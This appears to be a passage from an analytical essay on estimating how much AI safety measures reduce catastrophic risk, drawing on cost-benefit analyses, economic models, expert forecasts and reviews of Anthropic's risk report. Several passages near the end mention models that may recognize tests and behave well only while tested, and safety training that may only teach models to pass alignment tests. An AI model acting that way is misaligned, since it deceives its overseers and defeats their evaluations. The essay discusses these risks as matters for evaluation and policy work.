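Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They want governments to rely on it rather than on strong longtermism, because most voters wouldn't accept the sacrifices that strong longtermism could require. They assess a ten-year program against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which includes new vaccines and protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for dangerous germs, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and they put the combined risk at about 1.85% over the next decade, based on Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years.

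They assume that the program would cost less than $400 billion and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, an effectiveness of about 5%. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, an effectiveness of about 27%.

Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds like ours in 2025 that differ in the things we are unsure about, so that anything our evidence makes 55% likely is true in 55% of them. They claim that the program would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, which they call "a low bar", but say that a full defense would need more detail than they have room for. The thought experiment makes a small probability easier to picture but provides no evidence for it, because a skeptic can picture the same worlds and think the program succeeds in one in 10,000.

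The rest of the calculation uses standard figures. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the population, so lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest of the Department of Transportation's figures. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost now and receives the benefit in ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, well above the cost. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

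On the cautious assumptions, the program breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. On the favorable ones, 0.025 points is enough. Price matters just as much. Shulman and Thornley note that a measure costing $1 trillion for a 0.1-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious assumptions, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

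Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic about effectiveness than Jones. On his baseline curve, $400 billion removes about 0.5% of the risk. They expect the same money to remove 11 to 57 times that share. This may be partly because they have specific measures in mind and include pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already know something about preventing. But neither figure comes from evidence about what AI safety spending has achieved.

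The program also combines measures backed by very different evidence. Shulman and Thornley itemize roughly $320 billion in costs, of which about $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI. They can defend the pandemic measures without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. No similar calculation is available for AI. The program could pass the cost-benefit test because of its vaccines even if its AI research achieved nothing.

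Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 1% from AI over the decade. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI research and governance, judged separately, would be worth the cost if it removed only about 0.15% of that risk. They don't give a separate estimate of how much it would remove.

### A calculation from forecasters' estimates

A skeptic might object that these models start from a high baseline risk. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' lower estimates from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The superforecasters thought there was a 0.73% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050, and a 0.03% chance that it would cause extinction by then.

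The post calculates the value of removing 1% of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050, without estimating what any measure would achieve. At $7 million a life and a 3% discount rate, that reduction is worth about $8.4 billion to the United States. The AI experts in the tournament put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, which would raise the value to roughly $58 billion. If the United States valued foreign lives as highly as American ones, the superforecasters' estimate would justify spending about $217 billion on the same reduction.

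The author says these figures justify spending only if sufficiently cost-effective programs exist, thinks this "pretty likely", and admits to not having checked the calculations. A commenter agreed that measures costing less than $1 trillion could probably remove 1% of the total risk from all sources. They were less sure that measures costing less than $1 billion could do so, roughly the level needed to compete with the best malaria charities. The commenter had also never seen this kind of calculation used to justify a grant for reducing existential risk.

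### Models in which safety research may not work

Two recent papers by the economist Li Gan treat the productivity of AI safety research as the main unknown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), which calls it "one number that nobody knows", models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable, and making it safer. In the model, a company moving at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of losing control of AI during that time. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

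Gan asks whether a regulator could keep the risk below about 1% a month without delaying any advance by more than a year, since a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. Without further safety research, the monthly risk would end up at about 57 times the risk limit, so the research has to halve it almost six times. This takes about 17 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety and the research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply. The company has at most 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits.

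The 57% works like a break-even effectiveness. Gan also describes a policy that would work at a productivity of about 69%. The company first devotes everything to safety research, then develops its AI on the original schedule. By then it has more chips, so development takes a smaller share of its computing power. At that productivity, the policy lowers the risk from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the productivity of safety research matches Gan's main estimate, they lose only 4.1% under the least costly version of the policy.

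*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines a less drastic policy, in which the company moves computing power from customers to safety research without slowing development. Customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would have received over the 18 months. The risk falls from 75% to 51%, a relative reduction of 32%. If the baseline is lower, it falls from 25% to 14%, a relative reduction of 44%.

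The research is just as productive in the first case, since it roughly halves the cumulative hazard (the total of the monthly risks) in both. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not effectiveness. A 75% risk corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39, and halving that hazard still leaves a 50% risk, because a company that avoids one disaster may later suffer another. When the risk is small, halving the hazard nearly halves the probability. An effectiveness estimate made at a low baseline risk may therefore be too high when applied to a high one. The absolute reduction is still larger at the higher risk, at 24 percentage points compared with 11.

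Gan describes these results as a scenario built from judgements. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues provides a rough comparison. The experts thought pragmatic efforts would lower the chance of catastrophe from 17% to 9% for misalignment, from 17% to 7% for competition between AI developers, and from 21% to 12% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. These are relative reductions of 43% to 59%, somewhat more than Gan's second policy achieves and far more than Jones assumes from spending a whole year's GDP. But the experts weren't estimating what a particular budget would achieve, and Saeri and colleagues warn that a large drop may reflect how severe the experts thought a risk was to begin with, rather than how easy they thought it would be to reduce.

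## How well the effect of AI safety measures can be estimated

Many experts have published estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is, but few have said how much any particular measure would reduce that likelihood. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders of work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The organizers didn't ask how much a treaty, a law or a research program would reduce the risk.

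Survey respondents were also asked where extra resources should go. Advocacy and policy work ranked near the top, while technical safety research ranked tenth out of 14 options, chosen by only 15% of respondents. On average, respondents slightly favored spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expect human-level AI after 2032. These answers are hard to interpret because, as one commenter pointed out, some people may have meant that everything should grow, while others may have been dividing a fixed budget. Either way, a preference for advocacy over research doesn't show how much risk someone thinks either would remove.

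### Forecasts that include a policy

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI advances rapidly by 2030. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before the deaths reached that level. Their estimates are therefore too low to use as a baseline for judging those laws.

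Conditional forecasts come closer to measuring a policy's effectiveness. The forecaster estimates the probability of catastrophe both with the policy in force and without it. The Forecasting Research Institute lists such forecasts among its tools for finding promising policies.

Biologists, biosecurity researchers and superforecasters have made such forecasts about AI and epidemics. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. That is a risk reduction of 0.85 percentage points and an effectiveness of 68%. Unlike the experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues,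 these experts knew which measures they were judging. But the 68% is a poor guide to measures against an AI takeover, because biologists know much more about how epidemics start than anyone knows about how a takeover would start.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead, because the futures in which governments adopt a policy may differ in other ways from those in which they don't. Suppose there is an even chance of a frightening AI accident in the next few years. If it happens, the risk of a later catastrophe is 20% and governments have an 80% chance of passing a safety law. If it doesn't, the risk is 5% and they have a 20% chance of passing the law. Suppose also that the law has no effect on the risk. A perfectly accurate forecaster would report a 17% risk if the law passes and 8% if it doesn't, so the law would appear to roughly double the risk. To estimate the law's effectiveness, forecasters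 have to compare futures that are alike except for the law.

### Risk averted per career

A few people have tried to estimate how much risk one extra AI safety worker removes. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures this in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The post starts from a workforce of 350 people and presents three models.

| Model | Main assumption | Microdooms averted per career |
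|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | A workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points | 49 |
| Unequal impact | 10% of the people have 90% of the impact | 10 to 270 for a typical worker, 286 on average |
| Linear growth | Expanding to 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 percentage points | 10 |

All three results come from assuming a total effect for a workforce and dividing it among its members. An average of 286 microdooms across 350 people means the existing workforce already lowers the risk by ten percentage points, which nobody has shown. The diminishing-returns result matches a curve on which each doubling of the workforce removes about 1.2 percentage points. On that curve, the first 350 people together also remove about ten points, and someone joining a workforce of 3,500 would avert only five microdooms, compared with 49 for someone joining a workforce of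 350.

The post calls its models "extremely naive" but concludes that an extra career averts at least one microdoom, the same as the average per career in the earlier example of 10,000 careers. If the linear model overstates the workforce's effect by a factor of 1,000, a career averts a hundredth of a microdoom and saves 80 lives in expectation. Saving that many lives through the malaria program would cost $360,000, which is less than many careers cost.

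Other estimates are just as uncertain. A commenter on the post cited an older model of AI safety work that put the cost at $16 to $12,000 per life saved, counting only people now alive. The malaria program's $4,500 is within that range, so the model can't be used to tell which is the better use of money. Another commenter on such calculations suspected that most research loses its influence soon after publication, and wanted grant evaluators to rely more on their own sense of which research matters.

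None of the three models allows for work that increases the risk. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker who says that well-meant warnings about AI may have helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up AI progress. If they did, some of the people who gave those warnings had negative effectiveness, and more people like them would have increased the risk further.

### Building an estimate from steps

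Analysts can make their assumptions easier to check by dividing a measure's effect into steps. Suppose a proposed law would require companies to test new AI models and hold back any that fail. An analyst makes four estimates:

- The legislature has a 50% chance of adopting the law.
- If it does, 80% of companies will comply.
- The tests have a 50% chance of working.
- Working tests would block 40% of the routes to catastrophe, weighted by how likely each route is.

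Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the proposal's effectiveness is 8%. If the baseline risk is 10%, the proposal lowers it by 0.8 percentage points, to 9.2%.

The 80% figure is right only if the companies that comply account for 80% of the danger. If the remaining fifth of companies are reckless and account for half of the danger, the effectiveness falls to 5%. How to use the 50% chance of adoption depends on whose decision the analyst is judging. Legislators who can pass the law should leave that chance out, because they are deciding whether to adopt the law, and use an effectiveness of 16%. A campaign group should count only how much it changes the chance of adoption. If its lobbying raises that chance from 45% to 50%, it removes 0.8% of the risk, or 0.08 percentage points.

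An average can also conceal how much the possible results differ. Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when someone multiplies conditional probabilities that could each be wrong by factors of ten or more. Bates is writing about the risk of catastrophe, but estimates of an intervention's effectiveness have the same problem. In the example, the law removes 32% of the risk if the legislature adopts it and the tests work, which has a 25% chance of happening, and otherwise removes nothing. The average reduction is 8%, although neither outcome is an 8% reduction.

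Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about the opposite danger, that a chain of steps can make success look too unlikely by leaving out other paths to it. He was responding to someone who had multiplied four probabilities and got about a 5% chance that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors can revive people whose bodies or heads were frozen after death. Yudkowsky called it "one-sided rationality" to break down the ways of failing without also breaking down the ways of succeeding. If a cryonics company failed, for example, another might take over its frozen patients before they thawed, which he said had already happened once.

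The testing law could also reduce the risk if the legislature rejects it, because the debate might persuade companies responsible for 40% of the danger to adopt the same tests voluntarily. That adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 4%, and raises the total effectiveness to 12%. A fair analyst would look just as hard for ways the law could increase the risk. If passing it drove some development to a less careful country and raised the risk there by 6% of the baseline, the analyst would subtract half of that, or 3%, because the law has only an even chance of passing. The total would then be 9%.

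### Evidence that a safeguard is running

Companies can produce good evidence for some of these steps, such as how many models they tested or whether a filter was switched on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that the filters it uses to catch requests about biological weapons were off for 11 months, during which contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models. While they were off, the filters removed none of the risk from those exchanges, however well they perform in trials.

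A safety filter may not reduce risk much even when it is on. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. This is evidence that the safeguards work as designed. To estimate how much they lower the risk of catastrophe, we would also need to know what the blocked users would have done with the answers, whether they could have found the same information elsewhere, and how many others got past the filters.

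A low risk of catastrophe doesn't show that safeguards work, because the risk might be low without them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about whether its models are capable of covert harm, whether they are misaligned, and whether its precautions would prevent a catastrophe if they were. The first two help to estimate the baseline risk, and the third concerns the effectiveness of the precautions. For severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, Anthropic says only that its precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

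Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed these claims for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. (They had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it removed nothing.)

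If a model can't cause a catastrophe even without safeguards, the safeguards have almost no risk to remove, and an absence of disasters is no evidence of how well they would restrain a more capable model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) relied partly on an earlier model having been in use for weeks without a major incident. But a model incapable of serious sabotage would have the same record as a dangerous one under excellent control.

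AI capabilities also may not stay limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. If the next models can do serious harm, the safeguards' effectiveness will matter much more than it did in July.

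Companies publish models' scores on alignment tests, but Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether safety training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

Even a reliable test covers only the dangers its designers thought of. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the three kinds of danger in Anthropic's report (misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons) are not a complete list. In the testing example, this limit affects the 40%, which is the hardest of the four numbers to check because nobody can count unimagined routes to catastrophe.

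### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor reject published estimates of AI risk as guesses, and their reasons apply at least as strongly to estimates of effectiveness. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster's track record can't show who is good at judging rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which forecaster is better. Someone who never rates a safety measure below 1% effective would be at least as hard to identify, and might approve many useless measures.

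A safety measure's effectiveness is even harder to check than a forecast of catastrophe, which at least comes true or doesn't. If a country passes the testing law and no catastrophe follows, nobody can observe what would have happened without the law.

A government considering an AI safety law needs an estimate of the risk without that law. This baseline can include everything else that companies would do for safety. As one commentator pointed out, a forecaster who doesn't specify the baseline hasn't given a figure the government can use. The commentator also concluded that probabilities are useless for AI, because the risk without any safety work is harder to define than it is for other threats. With asteroids, it is easy to define the risk if people do nothing, and with climate change it is possible to describe a world without any effort to cut emissions. AI companies, however, make their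 systems more controllable as part of making a good product, so there is no realistic future in which they develop AI but do nothing about safety. The conclusion goes too far, because a government can estimate the effect of one law without considering such a future.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the same problem. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a claim that restrictions have negative effectiveness. Another reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They promised to argue for it in a later essay, but that argument would need the same kind of evidence that they demand from people who think restrictions would help.

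In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, then running the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a less sweeping argument for adjusting rough estimates, which applies even if they are as likely to be too low as too high. He thinks people should combine each estimate with what they expected before seeing it, and give the estimate less weight the more uncertain it is. In the simplest version, both the expectation and the estimate's error follow a bell curve, and each figure gets a weight of one divided by the square of its standard deviation, a measure of how far the truth tends to be from the figure.

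Suppose we expect AI safety measures to remove 0.5% of the risk on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The analyst estimates that the testing law would remove 8%, with a standard deviation of eight points. Our expectation then gets 64 times the weight of the estimate, and combining the two gives an adjusted effectiveness of about 0.6%. If better evidence reduced the estimate's standard deviation to two points and the estimate stayed at 8%, our expectation would get four times the weight and the adjusted figure would be 2%. A $1 billion measure against a 10% risk of a $1 trillion loss breaks even at 1% effectiveness, so the law would be worth its cost only with the better evidence.

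A larger estimate can justify a smaller expected effect if its uncertainty grows with it. If, before seeing any estimate, we expected an effect of zero with a standard deviation of one point, then an estimate of one point with an error of one point would raise our expectation to half a point. An estimate of ten points with an error of ten would raise it to only a tenth of a point. This is a good reason to be cautious about claims that a speculative plan would remove most of the danger.

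Karnofsky's adjustment requires a starting expectation, and there is no record of measures against AI catastrophe from which to calculate one. An optimist who expected 5% instead of 0.5% would approve the law even on the weak evidence. The result also depends on the bell curve. If most measures do nothing but a few work extremely well, a high estimate should be trusted more than it is in this calculation, because the measure may be one of the few that work.

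People make the problem worse when they compare many measures and choose the one with the highest estimate, because that estimate will tend to be too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. Suppose ten measures would each remove exactly 5% of the risk, and analysts' estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of three percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 9.6%, but a government that picks that measure will remove only 5% of the risk. With a hundred such measures, the highest estimate will typically be about 12.5%.

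### Deciding without a precise figure

These are strong reasons not to trust an estimate of 8%, but the decision may be the same whether the figure is 8% or 4%. If the testing law breaks even at an effectiveness of 1%, it is still worth adopting even if the analyst's figure is seven times too high. Mueller and Stewart's conclusion about domestic security spending didn't depend on a precise estimate either, because the spending failed their test even if it removed all of the risk.

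It is often easy to find an upper limit on a measure's effectiveness. No step in the chain can exceed 100%, so the effectiveness from that path can't exceed the smallest step. If the tests address only 0.5% of the danger, the law can't remove more than 0.5% through testing, which is short of 1% whatever the compliance rate. A lower limit is harder to find, because showing that the law removes at least 1% of the risk means showing that it works to some extent, and Cotra thinks it is difficult to put confident limits on the danger even a few months ahead. Limits are therefore more useful for rejecting weak measures than for proving that good ones are worth the money.

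Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a way to choose policies without estimating how well they prevent catastrophe. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. If a policy's other benefits are enough to justify it, it doesn't also need to prevent catastrophe. But as a reader replied, governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk is high. A set of measures, each justified by its other benefits, might do very little against the danger that led people to ask for them.

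Comparing two safety measures takes less information than estimating the effect of either one. Suppose two versions of the testing law would have the same chance of adoption, compliance and coverage, but the test in one catches 60% of the dangerous models that researchers plant and the test in the other catches 30%. If that ratio holds for real dangerous models, the better test removes twice as much risk, whatever the baseline risk and the probabilities of the other steps. This is enough to choose between the tests, but not to decide whether either is a better use of money than a malaria program.

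The optimizer's curse makes rankings less reliable when some estimates are much more uncertain than others. Suppose a well-studied measure removes 6% of the risk, and ten speculative ones each remove 2%, but their estimates have a standard deviation of four percentage points. The highest speculative estimate will typically be about 8%, so it will often rank above the well-studied measure, which is three times as effective. Karnofsky's adjustment helps because it reduces the speculative estimates the most.

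Uncertainty can also be a reason to pay for a trial first, as in the earlier example, even when a measure isn't yet worth adopting. Suppose a government could pass the testing law at a cost of $20 billion to reduce a 10% risk of a $1 trillion loss. The law would remove 32% of the risk if the tests work and none if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The law is worth $16 billion on average, which is less than it costs, so the government shouldn't pass it yet. If a trial showed that the tests work, the law would be worth $32 billion, for a net benefit of $12 billion. The trial has an even chance of showing this, so it is worth up to $6 billion.

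Forecasters can help identify which questions are most useful to answer. For *Conditional trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. The participants estimated the probability of AI-related extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that could serve as indicators. The institute also analyzed how informative different questions would be. Forecasters could use the same method to judge how well a safety measure works, by asking which early result, such as a failed trial or widespread evasion of a testing rule, would most change their view of it. Many such questions can be answered within a few years, so forecasters could build the kind of track record that Narayanan and Kapoor say is impossible for extinction.

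A trial on today's models would still leave some doubt about more capable ones. One limitation listed in Anthropic's report is that the company's models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave well only during the test. Suppose a successful trial means only a 70% chance that the tests would work against a dangerous system, and a failed trial means a 30% chance. After a success, the law would be worth $22.4 billion, just $2.4 billion more than it costs. The government should then pay no more than $1.2 billion for the trial.
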